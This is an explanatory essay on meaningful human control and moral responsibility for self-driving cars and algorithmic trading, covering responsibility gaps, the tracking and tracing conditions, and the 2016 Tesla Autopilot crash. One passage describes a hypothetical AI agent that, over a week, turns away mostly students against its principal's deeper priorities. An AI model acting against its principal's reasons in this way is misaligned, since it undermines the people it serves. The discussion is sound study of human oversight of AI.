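# Meaningful human control and human reasoning in automated driving and trading

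## Human control and responsibility when machines decide

Meaningful human control is control strong enough, and of the right kind, to make it fair to hold people responsible for what an automated system does. The phrase comes from diplomatic arguments about autonomous weapons in the 2010s. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers have since applied it to civilian systems, including cars that steer themselves and programs that trade on financial markets. Both act faster than a person can deliberate, and some act on patterns that nobody can put into words.

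In a hypothetical case, a man is travelling home on a dual carriageway while his car's software steers and controls the speed. A van has broken down in his lane, and the car brakes hard and stops a metre short. The man hardly decided to brake, since he noticed the van only when the seat belt caught him. Now suppose the software mistakes the back of the van for a roadside sign and the car does not brake. The man is looking at the radio and has stopped thinking about the road, and the engineers never thought about that particular van, so the car hits it without anyone having decided that it should.

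In a second invented case, an investment firm's program sells 40,000 shares in a bakery chain that nobody at the firm was thinking about that morning. An analyst finds that the program sold because a score fell below a threshold. The score came from a statistical model that the firm had fitted to ten years of prices. The analyst can print every number in the calculation but can't answer a client who asks what was wrong with the bakeries.

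### Reasons and causes

The analyst has a list of causes. A cause brings an event about, while a reason is a consideration that counts for or against doing something. Rust can cause a brake to fail without counting in favour of the failure, whereas a child in the road is a reason to brake even if nobody does.

Philosophers distinguish reasons by their role. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, because it helps to justify the tax. It may also be the minister's motivating reason, the one she acted on. But she may have acted because her husband owns a company that sells low-sugar drinks, in which case her motivating reason is a bad one even though the tax is just as justified. An earlier version of the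 entry adds the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because he believes she is unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but since she was faithful, the fact that he believed otherwise is what explains the killing.

Reasons can also conflict, as when the van ahead is a reason to brake hard but a lorry close behind is a reason to brake gently or change lane. A good driver gives each reason its due weight, often without thinking in words. It is disputed whether a program ever weighs reasons in this sense, but the people around it certainly have them. The man wanted to get home unhurt, and the firm wanted to sell shares that were likely to fall. We can ask whether any given stop or sale responded to those reasons.

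### Control and knowledge

Reasons bear on responsibility because holding a person responsible often begins with asking for her reasons. A driver who swerved owes the other driver an explanation, but she does not owe one for everything her body or her car brings about. Philosophers usually set two conditions for responsibility. The person must have had adequate control over the action, and her state of knowledge must have made it proper to hold her accountable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

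Someone pushed through a shop window by a crowd fails the control condition. A well-known case from the philosopher Judith Thomson illustrates the knowledge condition. You come home and flip the light switch, and by coincidence this causes a flash next door that badly burns your neighbour. You had full control of the switch, but few people would blame you, because you did not know this would happen. Ignorance is not always an excuse, however. A driver who does not know that her brakes are worn because she has not had them checked for six years ought to have known.

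For ordinary machines, the two conditions make it clear who is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, a philosopher then at the University of Kassel, treats the operating manual as the document that transfers control from the maker to the user. The manual describes what the device will do, so the user can predict its behaviour and takes on responsibility by switching it on. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault, because no one expects a candle to explode.

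### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that machines which learn break this arrangement. A technician on Earth might steer a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm, the technician could not have prevented it, so society blames nobody and absorbs the loss. Another vehicle might choose its own route, using a program that records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the technician gave no command, and the programmer can answer that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars, which was not in the program at launch.

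Matthias also gives the example of lifts in a tall office building that learn its traffic patterns and adjust to them. One of them strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will fall in the long run, but still be unable to predict what the lift will do on a given morning. Systems that learn by trial and error while in use must make errors during use, because they learn from them. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to bear the responsibility. This creates a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm but it would be unfair to hold any human responsible.

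His argument is weakest in a footnote, where he allows that the lift company might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. This concedes a good deal, because a company that releases a machine knowing it will err in ways nobody can list does know something relevant, and it chose to release the machine. Much of the later dispute is about how far that general knowledge supports blame for one particular harm.

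Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, reached a similar conclusion from the ethics of war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system did not malfunction; it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow considers who could be charged with the crime. The programmers may have warned the army of the system's limits, and a system that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible for shells that miss their target. But if the machine really picks its own targets, Sparrow thinks, the officer would be answering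 for decisions he did not control. The machine itself cannot be guilty in any useful sense, because punishment requires something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to bear the blame themselves. He concludes that using the weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who is punished. He grants, however, that the autonomous weapons of his day were still like artillery. By that standard, a car that keeps its lane and distance is also like artillery, and someone is responsible for what it does. Matthias's version of the responsibility gap applies more widely in ordinary life, since it requires only a machine that learns and a maker who cannot predict its behavior.

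### From weapons to cars and markets

In March 2013 a British defence minister told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons would "always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law of weapons, compared this promise with the Ministry of Defence's doctrine. In that doctrine, the ministry described it as only a small technical step for an unmanned aircraft to fire based on its sensors alone, and held that this could be legal. Article 36 pointed out that a human always sets some parameters of a mission, so promising "human control" rules out almost nothing. It asked the government to commit to *meaningful* human control over each individual attack. This would require that the operator and planners have adequate information about the target, the context and the likely effects, that a human take a positive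 action to start the attack, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack be accountable for the outcome.

Earlier documents had mentioned human control, but Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with moving it to the centre of the debate. Many governments that rejected a ban quickly accepted the phrase. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, suggest that they did so because it left room for some autonomous functions, people without technical training could understand it, and diplomats could use it without defining autonomy. Its supporters knew that it was also vague. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for a United Nations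 meeting in April 2016, explain that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept still needs a definition.

There was little disagreement that having a person present is not enough for meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but they call the human's control over it "far from meaningful". The person knows nothing about the target and has no basis for ever declining to press.

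Horowitz and Scharre argue that people can depend on a machine for their information and still have control. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range acts entirely on what sensors and computers report, and may have only seconds to do it. But the pilot understands the missile and the situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. For the same reason, Horowitz and Scharre object to a standard proposed by a group of robotics and arms-control experts, which would require commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off the attack. Even a catapult would fail this standard, because nobody can recall the stone once it is launched. Under their own test, people must make informed, conscious decisions and have enough information to judge whether the act is lawful, and the weapon must be tested and its operator trained to use it.

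Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, note that a person pressing a button may also control only part of a process while the morally important part happens elsewhere, or may have every switch within reach but lack the psychological capacity to respond in time. They developed the slogan "meaningful human control" into a philosophical theory with a "tracking" condition on how a system responds to human reasons and a "tracing" condition on how outcomes lead back to a human. They also proposed applying the theory to self-driving cars. The 2024 handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduce covers transport, medicine and decision-support software as well as weapons. The threats to control that they list include the two in the invented cases above, that systems decide too quickly for anyone to step in and that even their designers find them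 hard to understand.

Sparrow had already doubted that a rule requiring human approval would last. Automated weapons are worth having because they are fast, and a human slows them down, so each side in a conflict has an incentive to remove the human before the other does. Competing trading firms are in much the same position, although they make far more decisions, with less at stake in each.

### What the control is for

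Someone who demands human control may want any of several things, and they call for different arrangements.

Human control is often meant to improve safety. In that case, a person should be involved wherever tests show that this reduces mistakes, and there may well be no such place. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating control for this reason, since a self-driving car does not get drunk. If a ship's defences must hit an incoming missile within seconds, the useful human decision may be whether to switch the system on.

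Responsibility is a different aim. It requires that everybody knows beforehand who answers for what, and that this person understands the system well enough to have a justified belief about what it will do. The requirements also vary with the kind of responsibility. A law can make a machine's owner pay for damage whether or not the owner controlled anything, but that does not show that the owner deserves blame. Accountability in the narrow sense of knowing why one outcome occurred and not another may need no human at the controls, since software can sometimes provide the explanation.

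Some people believe that a machine which kills someone, or decides a dying patient's treatment, violates that person's dignity even if it makes no errors. They will want a human to take the final step, and an official who answers for the system from a distance will not satisfy them. Fair procedure also requires a role for the people affected by the decision. A prisoner whose parole depends on a risk score needs to be able to see how the score was produced and contest it, which makes the prisoner's consent or dissent part of the control.

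The last purpose is reassurance. A safety driver in an automated car may make passengers and pedestrians more willing to trust it without changing the number of accidents. There can be legitimate reasons for this, but the role is awkward for the driver, who may be blamed for a crash that nobody seriously expected them to prevent.

### Who does what in an automated car

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, which regulators and manufacturers widely use. A level describes a feature while it is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels during a journey.

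| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Watches the road throughout and takes over when the system fails |
| 3 | Drives itself in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
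| 4 | Drives itself in set conditions and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong | Nothing; the car may be empty |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

The step from level 2 to level 3 changes responsibility more than one might expect from the numbering. At level 2 the car may handle an hour of motorway without help, but the person in the seat is still a driver who must supervise it and notice when it fails. The man with the van was at level 2, even if he thought otherwise. At level 3 the car watches the road, and the person remains as a backup driver. At level 4 no backup driver is needed. A driverless taxi operates at this level within a certain area or in certain weather, and its passengers have no duty to drive.

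### What a trading firm's staff do all day

In algorithmic trading, a program decides the timing, price or size of orders (instructions to an exchange to buy or sell) with little or no human intervention. The program can send, change or cancel an order in far less than a thousandth of a second, while a person needs roughly a quarter of a second to react to a light.

Some of these programs carry out a decision that a human has already made. If a pension fund wants to sell a million shares, for example, the program splits the sale into hundreds of small orders through the day so that the price does not collapse. Others make markets by continuously offering to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference. Others look for signs that a price is about to move, as the program that sold the bakeries did, and these programs also choose what to trade.

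The staff choose hardly any of the individual trades. Researchers look for patterns in past prices and test whether a strategy would have made money. Programmers turn the strategy into code and release new versions. Risk managers set caps on order size, total holdings and daily losses, and the software checks each order against those caps before sending it. Before the market opens, someone checks that the data have loaded and that the firm's records of its holdings are correct. During trading hours, people monitor positions, profits, order rates and alarms, and may slow a strategy down, change a setting or telephone the exchange. If something goes badly wrong and someone notices in time, they can use a kill switch to cancel all the firm's orders at once. After the close, they match the day's trades against the exchange's records and look into any odd ones.

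## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

Nobody at a trading firm decides on most of the orders its programs send, and a supervising driver decides on few of the movements her car makes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think such people can still have control without deciding on each act. On their account, people control a system when its behaviour would change if their reasons changed, and when at least one of them understands it well enough to answer for it. They based the account on an older theory of human action that was not about machines.

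### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published that theory in 1998. It is a form of compatibilism, the view that a person can be responsible for an action even if earlier causes fully explain it. Fischer and Ravizza focus on the process that produced the action, such as careful deliberation, habit or a craving, which they call the mechanism. A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism behind it is moderately reason-responsive and is her own.

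A mechanism is moderately reason-responsive if it leads the person to recognise reasons in a wide range of situations and to act on them in at least some. Suppose an agoraphobic woman sees a man collapse outside her house. She knows she could safely help him and ought to, but her phobia keeps her indoors and would do so however strong the reason. Her neighbour also sees the man, but stays in to watch the football. He would have gone out for his own daughter, so his mechanism does respond to reasons, and he is to blame for ignoring this one. We imagine other situations only to find out what the actual mechanism is like, much as we call a glass fragile because it would break if dropped.

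The mechanism must also be the person's own. Brainwashing could leave a man able to weigh reasons, but with values his captors gave him. For Fischer and Ravizza, a mechanism becomes a person's own when she takes responsibility for it. She does this by believing, based on evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for the effects. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin knows the coin is random, so she cannot blame it afterwards.

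Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine such as an autopilot as part of the mechanism through which people act, even though it is outside their heads. They ask Fischer and Ravizza's two questions about the whole mechanism, including the people. Their choice of a compatibilist theory matters because, if responsibility required a special human power to escape causes, handing a decision to a machine might end responsibility at once, and better design could not restore it.

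### Tracking

For the first condition they also draw on Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final. You fetch a coffee, come back to see Federer serving at match point, and switch off, sure that he has won. In fact rain stopped play while you were in the kitchen, and the BBC was showing last year's final between the same two men. Play later resumes and Federer does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you did not know it. Nozick holds that for a person to know something, it must be true, she must believe it, and two conditionals must hold:

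- If it were not true, she would not believe it.
- If it were true, she would believe it.

The tennis belief fails the test because you would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost. A belief that passes the test tracks the fact, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

A car's cameras and software track pedestrians if they would detect a pedestrian who was in the road and would detect none if the road were empty. Control also requires the machine's actions to respond to people's reasons. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls these two relations world-tracking and reason-tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires both. A decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software separate a person from the outcome. Probabilistic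 programs can meet this condition, but someone has to decide how reliable they must be for their purpose.

Their example of failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did very well on new pictures, but its answers depended on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures and not the husky pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To track wolves, it would also have to label wolves correctly on grass, and not label huskies as wolves on any background. A good score on a set of photographs cannot show that it does this if the set contains no huskies in snow.

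The program that sold the bakery shares may have the same fault. Its model could have learned a real sign of trouble in a business, or a pattern that merely accompanied trouble during those ten years. The profits would look the same in either case until the pattern stopped accompanying trouble.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails to track human reasons with a person acting under the influence of a phobia or a strong drug. Such a system may be efficient and even serve a good end, but people have only causal control over it, not the rational control that responsibility requires. The remedy may be to change the system's surroundings rather than build a more capable machine. For example, a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy the tracking condition if the road authority gives it a separate lane.

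### Tracing

A drunk driver who hits someone may have been unable to respond to any reason at the time. We still blame her because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. Philosophers use the term "tracing" for following responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier moment when the person had control. Tracing can also place responsibility on someone else, such as a man who drugged the driver's tea.

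With a machine, the trail may pass through dozens of people. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition it must reach at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who meets two requirements:

- She understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- She understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects because of her role.

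A group can easily meet both requirements without any one member meeting both. The programmers of a weapon may know exactly where it fails but regard its use as the commander's responsibility. The commander may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because she lacks training. This leaves a responsibility gap that naming the commander in a regulation does not close. The condition is also meant to prevent harm, since someone who knows a system's limits and her own responsibility for it has a motive to act before anything goes wrong.

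Users therefore have a duty to check in advance that a system will let them do what they ought to do. Van den Hoven had argued in earlier work that a pilot must check the cockpit for this before he enters it, or have someone check on his behalf. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that work in fractions of a second. Pilots normally defer to them but may override them, for instance when the other pilot is obviously ignoring his own system. If a pilot could have checked but did not, and is then locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to that omission.

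Pilots cannot inspect everything, however. They rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of those people fails, responsibility may lie with that person rather than the pilot. Designers therefore have a matching duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. A carmaker would breach this duty if it changed how its cars brake in an overnight software update and did not tell the owners.

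### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition does not specify which reasons are "relevant". In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed a way to arrange the candidates. They drew partly on the work of John Michon, a traffic psychologist who in 1985 divided driving into strategic planning (choosing a route), tactical manoeuvres (overtaking) and operational control (steering and braking). Each layer limits the one below. This describes the driver's tasks well, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought it set too low a standard for control. Software can perform Michon's tasks as well as a person can, and a passenger might count as in control merely because the car is heading for the address she typed.

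Their other starting point was the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe observed in 1957 that an intention can coincide with an act, as when someone opens a door intentionally, or be the purpose of the act, as when he opens the door in order to steal. It can also exist before any action, as when he intends to see a film tonight. We make sense of what people do by relating these intentions to one another. Michael Bratman later described how plans persist over time and constrain the smaller intentions people form along the way.

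Mecacci and Santoni de Sio combine these ideas in a scale from proximal to distal reasons. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to the behaviour, such as the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and more remote, such as the plan to get home safely or a rule of the highway code. In one of their examples, quoted by the philosopher Veluwenkamp (2022), a car steers to the right. The driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day, and each of these reasons explains the turn. Drivers typically supply the proximal reasons, while governments supply some of the most distal ones through the law.

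A system can respond to all the near reasons and still miss the distant ones. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary AI agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sound reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, though, most of the people it turns away are students, who tend to write at short notice. The head considers supervising students one of her main duties, so she would have objected to this pattern even though she could have defended each refusal.

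Near and distant reasons can also conflict. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a two-rule algorithm that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered as an illustration:

1. The system may act on a proximal reason only when no more distal reason stands against it.
2. Among the reasons that pass rule 1, it acts on the nearest one.

In their story, Lucy distrusts her car's autopilot and drives herself home through fog. The car follows her steering until its sensors detect a wreck in her lane. It then overrides her and swerves around the wreck, because her intention to keep straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. John comes along the same road with his autopilot on. He sees the wreck but is too tired to stop and help, so he presses the accelerator. His car disables the pedals and steering wheel and pulls over, because the legal duty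 to help is more distal than his plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend this car and note that other algorithms could give drivers more freedom.

Taken literally, the rules require the car to hold a driver to the speed limit even if she is speeding to clear a level crossing before a train arrives, because her reason is proximal and conflicts with a law. A designer can prevent this by entering the protection of life as a still more distal reason. But the designer has then ranked the reasons by importance, and the scale only records that ranking. Milder conflicts of this sort are common on the road, and researchers have used one, a car held up behind a cyclist, to test tracking.

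### The 2016 Tesla crash

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling east on a divided highway near Williston, Florida, in a Tesla Model S. Its Autopilot, a level 2 system, was steering and keeping to the speed he had set, 74 miles an hour. According to *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a lorry coming the other way turned left across both eastbound lanes. The car struck the trailer, killing Brown.

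Habib's summary of the car's data for the US road safety regulator, *Investigation PE 16-007*, shows that the automatic emergency braking gave no warning and did not brake. Brown did not brake or steer either. EHS Today (2017), a workplace-safety magazine, reported that he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for relying too much on the automation. Fortune (2017) reported that the NTSB also named Autopilot's "operational design" as a contributing factor, because the design let drivers go for long periods without steering or watching the road, contrary to Tesla's own warnings.

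It is doubtful whether anyone satisfied the tracing condition. Tesla's engineers were well placed to know what the software could miss, but the company told drivers that supervision was their job. Brown had received repeated warnings and presumably knew this. He may not have known how the system could fail, or how badly people monitor a machine that seldom fails, and the name "Autopilot" probably made this worse. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that a person be "in the position to understand", and Tesla could reply that a driver with a manual and repeated warnings was in that position. Whether he was depends on a psychological question, whether warnings can give an ordinary driver an accurate idea of his own attention span. Later lawsuits against Tesla depended on similar questions.

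On tracking, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car responded well to Brown's proximal reasons, because it would have stopped if he had pressed the brake in time. But he also wanted to arrive alive, and the system failed to respond to that. The software did not detect the trailer. Before that, it had not detected that Brown was in no state to take over, so it did not slow down and stop at the roadside.

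The failure to detect Brown's inattention is the more revealing of the two. Any sensor can miss something, and a car built in 1990 can't detect lorries at all, but its driver looks out for them. Autopilot did enough of the driving that Brown stopped looking, and nothing replaced his attention, so neither he nor the car was still responding to his wish to get home.

The NTSB's proposed remedies fit this diagnosis. Its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists effective monitoring of driver engagement, and safeguards that prevent drivers from using partial automation in conditions it was not designed for. The problem has persisted since these recommendations, and in March 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system.

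A car that monitors its driver and pulls over when the driver fails to respond is more automated than Brown's was, and it would have served Brown's reasons better. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can mean more human control if it makes the system more responsive to the relevant human reasons. Control in this sense does not require having one's hands on the wheel. When Lucy's car swerved, it gave her more control over whether she got home.

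John's car is a harder case because it stopped responding to John in order to respond to legislators and the people in the wreck. The car was under human control, but not John's, so anyone who claims that a new feature increases human control should specify whose. More automation may also improve tracking while weakening tracing, because somebody has to understand each added function.

### Whose reasons count, and what if they are bad?

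Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track, as long as they are human. A system can fail to respond to its operator's reasons and still be under meaningful human control if it responds to the relevant reasons of designers or lawmakers. For cars, they suggest the system should follow all traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's idiosyncratic reading of them.

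One objection is that this definition leaves open which reasons are relevant, so two people could agree on every fact about a car and still disagree on whether it is under meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and see the choice of reasons as a moral decision that cannot be settled by definition. That seems right, but a manufacturer could then declare relevant whatever reasons its cars already track, so somebody else has to choose the relevant reasons.

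The reasons may also be bad. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack for that reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that the weapon is under meaningful human control, since it responds to her reasons and she understands what she is doing. They do not see this as a problem for their account, because control of this kind makes people answerable for what a system does but does not guarantee that they will do good with it. If anything, the commander is easier to convict than she would be if the weapon had acted unpredictably.

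### Which kind of reason?

Veluwenkamp, a colleague of the account's founders at Delft University of Technology, objected that its supporters used the word "reason" for intentions, plans and goals, which are not the same thing. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly believes that it will rain, so she has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. The example raises the question of which kind of reason a system should track.

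Veluwenkamp draws on Fischer and Ravizza to argue that the relevant reasons are normative. A drug addict with an irresistible craving has motivating reasons: her desire for a high and her belief that the drug will provide it. She lacks control because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop. If meaningful human control gets its appeal from this theory, it must also concern normative reasons. Reasons of either kind can be near or distant on the proximity scale. The Florida crash supports his view. Brown was apparently unaware of the trailer, so it did not motivate him in the last seconds, but it was still an excellent reason to brake.

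His view is hard to reconcile with the case of the commander. Her weapon responds to her own reasons for the attack but not to the much stronger reasons against it. On his reading, it therefore fails the tracking condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it meets. It would be absurd for her to escape blame because of that failure.

Kozlovski raises a different problem, which is that a car that tracked only normative reasons might refuse to drive a gambler to a casino where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. Most people would be glad if a car refused to run over a neighbour's flower bed, but they would not want it to overrule their choice of destination. One solution is to limit the matters on which the car's software may act, excluding the passenger's choice of destination. Another is to say that people's freedom to run their own lives is itself a normative reason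 for the car to go where they ask.

Veluwenkamp's second argument concerns responsibility. Some reasons are agent-relative, which means that they refer to the person who has them. I have a reason to visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother. Others are agent-neutral. If the reason for the visit is that it will produce some happiness, then anyone who could produce as much has an equally strong reason. Classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The argument then runs as follows:

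1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. In this account, the tracking condition plays an important part in that.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, no set of reasons belongs to the operator rather than the designer, so tracking them cannot point to either.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

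Veluwenkamp sees three options for supporters. They can reject such theories, but that is a large commitment for a design framework. They can return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but then they can no longer draw on Fischer and Ravizza for support. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that purpose. He prefers the last option, which also resolves the case of the commander, who is responsible because she understood the weapon and her role.

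Baum and colleagues try to preserve the link between tracking and responsibility. They argue that many of people's reasons come from their roles. The head of the research group must protect her students' time as their supervisor and keep manuscripts confidential as a member of her institution. An agent that tracks these reasons tracks hers in particular, even if the morality behind them applies to everyone. They concede that this works only where there is such a person. It works well for a personal assistant but is less helpful in traffic, because Brown, Tesla's engineers and the regulator all had roles that gave them reason to prevent the collision. To tell which of them failed, we need to know what each of them understood, as well as what reason they had. Veluwenkamp's third option therefore looks better for cars.

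### Reasons that do not settle the matter

Kozlovski, also at Delft, accepts that systems should respond to reasons but doubts that the reasons always support only one answer. He borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't exactly equal either, because then a slightly higher salary for lawyers would decide the choice, and it usually doesn't. More information may not help. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and believes it is common.

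Kozlovski gives the example of an officer whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages. Officers have responded to such mutinies both by negotiating and by ordering executions. The officer must weigh justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to have a program give each consideration a number and calculate the best response, because there may be no best response. Restricting a system to normative reasons does not help, since these are the reasons that fail to settle the choice. He also argues that giving each reason a numerical "proximity value" would presuppose a common unit that may not exist.

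That last criticism is slightly unfair to Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who said that only the relative positions on their scale matter, and one can order reasons without a unit of measurement. But a form of Kozlovski's objection still holds, because their algorithm gives a verdict in every conflict, even when the reasons support none, based on how far each reason is from the action.

The problem affects tracing too. Suppose a program recommends giving a donated organ to patient A over patient B, whose claim is different but no weaker. The program's explanation is that A is younger. The doctor can say that A was an acceptable choice, but she still can't tell B's family why A was chosen over B, who had advantages of his own.

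Kozlovski mentions several possible remedies without settling on one. The system could detect such cases and pass them to a person. Designers could adopt a more precise version of a vague standard and accept that the choice of version is arbitrary. Or a person could commit to one option, which in the philosopher Ruth Chang's view gives that person a new reason for it. There is usually time to ask a doctor in a hospital, but there is no time to ask the driver of a car at 70 miles an hour, and even less time to ask a person during automated trading. In driving and trading, somebody must therefore settle the matter beforehand and answer for how they did it.

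Baum and colleagues describe a procedure for handling this underdetermination. The person who delegates to an AI agent writes down the purposes, limits and values the agent must respect, inspects what it did, and revises the document. She also keeps the document open to challenge, since reasonable people might have written it differently. The procedure does not remove the underdetermination, but it leaves a record of who resolved it.

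It is unclear how much this matters for driving, and Kozlovski himself calls for real cases to show how widespread the problem is. Whether to brake for the trailer in Florida was not underdetermined, and neither is most of what a car must do on a motorway.

### Four properties to design for

An engineer cannot do much with the instruction to track relevant moral reasons. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), written by engineers, designers and philosophers at Delft, derives four more concrete properties from tracking and tracing. It applies them to a partly automated car and to a program that scores job applicants from video interviews.

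Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues first call for an explicit moral operational design domain. Carmakers already define an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which a system can work. The moral version would add what the system ought to do there. Everyone knows that a hammer should be used to drive nails and not to injure people, but someone has to spell out the acceptable uses of a complex system. For a car, the relevant reasons might include safety, shorter journeys and independence for older people, and these can conflict.

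People and software also need compatible representations of the task, the situation and each other's limits. If the driver believes the car is in charge while its software is set to leave the decision to the driver, neither is controlling the car. In hiring, the employer, the applicants and the program may each use a different definition of "teamwork".

The third property is that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but if the alarm sounds at the last second, he lacks the ability to use it, so it is unfair to give him the responsibility. Brown had authority over everything, but his car did little to keep him able to use it. A manager who signs off on a program's list of candidates without assessing them is in a similar position, though she has more time to do something about it.

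The last property links the system's actions to human decisions. People who make morally significant decisions about the system should be aware of their responsibility at the time, and investigators should be able to trace any outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. This requires developers to record design choices and the reasons for them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this property may be more demanding than the original tracing condition.

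They hold that a system which completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, though a system with all four could still fall short. The properties come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. Researchers have begun to measure this for drivers. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines data on how people handle a partly automated car with questionnaires on how much control they feel they have.

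## Responsibility for decisions whose reasons nobody can state

When the client asked what was wrong with the bakeries, the analyst could have given a causal account of the computation. But the client probably wanted a justification, meaning facts that favoured selling, such as rising debts. She may also have wanted to know which considerations the program's decision was based on, in case they were silly.

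A decision can be justified even if it was made for bad reasons. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the example of a chess player who makes a move because it leaves the board looking balanced. The move may be the best one available, but because the player chose it for a bad reason, nobody should rely on their advice about the next move.

Robbins, a philosopher at Delft, adds that a good record is not an explanation. If the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge in a patient, her reputation does not justify the mistake.

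Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call a piece of information a system's motivating reason if it plays a certain role in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. In this sense, snow was the wolf program's reason for calling a husky a wolf.

### What the person who approves a decision must know

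Their paper, which predates the one about the AI agent that turned students away, argues that such reasons matter for responsibility. The argument has five premises:

1. When an AI system contributes to a serious wrong, it is desirable that someone can fairly be blamed.
2. Often nobody who built or bought the system can fairly be blamed, so a human in the loop should make the decision.
3. That person is responsible only if she is in a position to know what she is doing, under the descriptions that matter.
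4. If she cannot find out why the system recommended what it did, she is often not in that position.
5. An explanation in terms of the system's reasons can put her in that position.

They conclude that systems which support such decisions should be able to give reasons.

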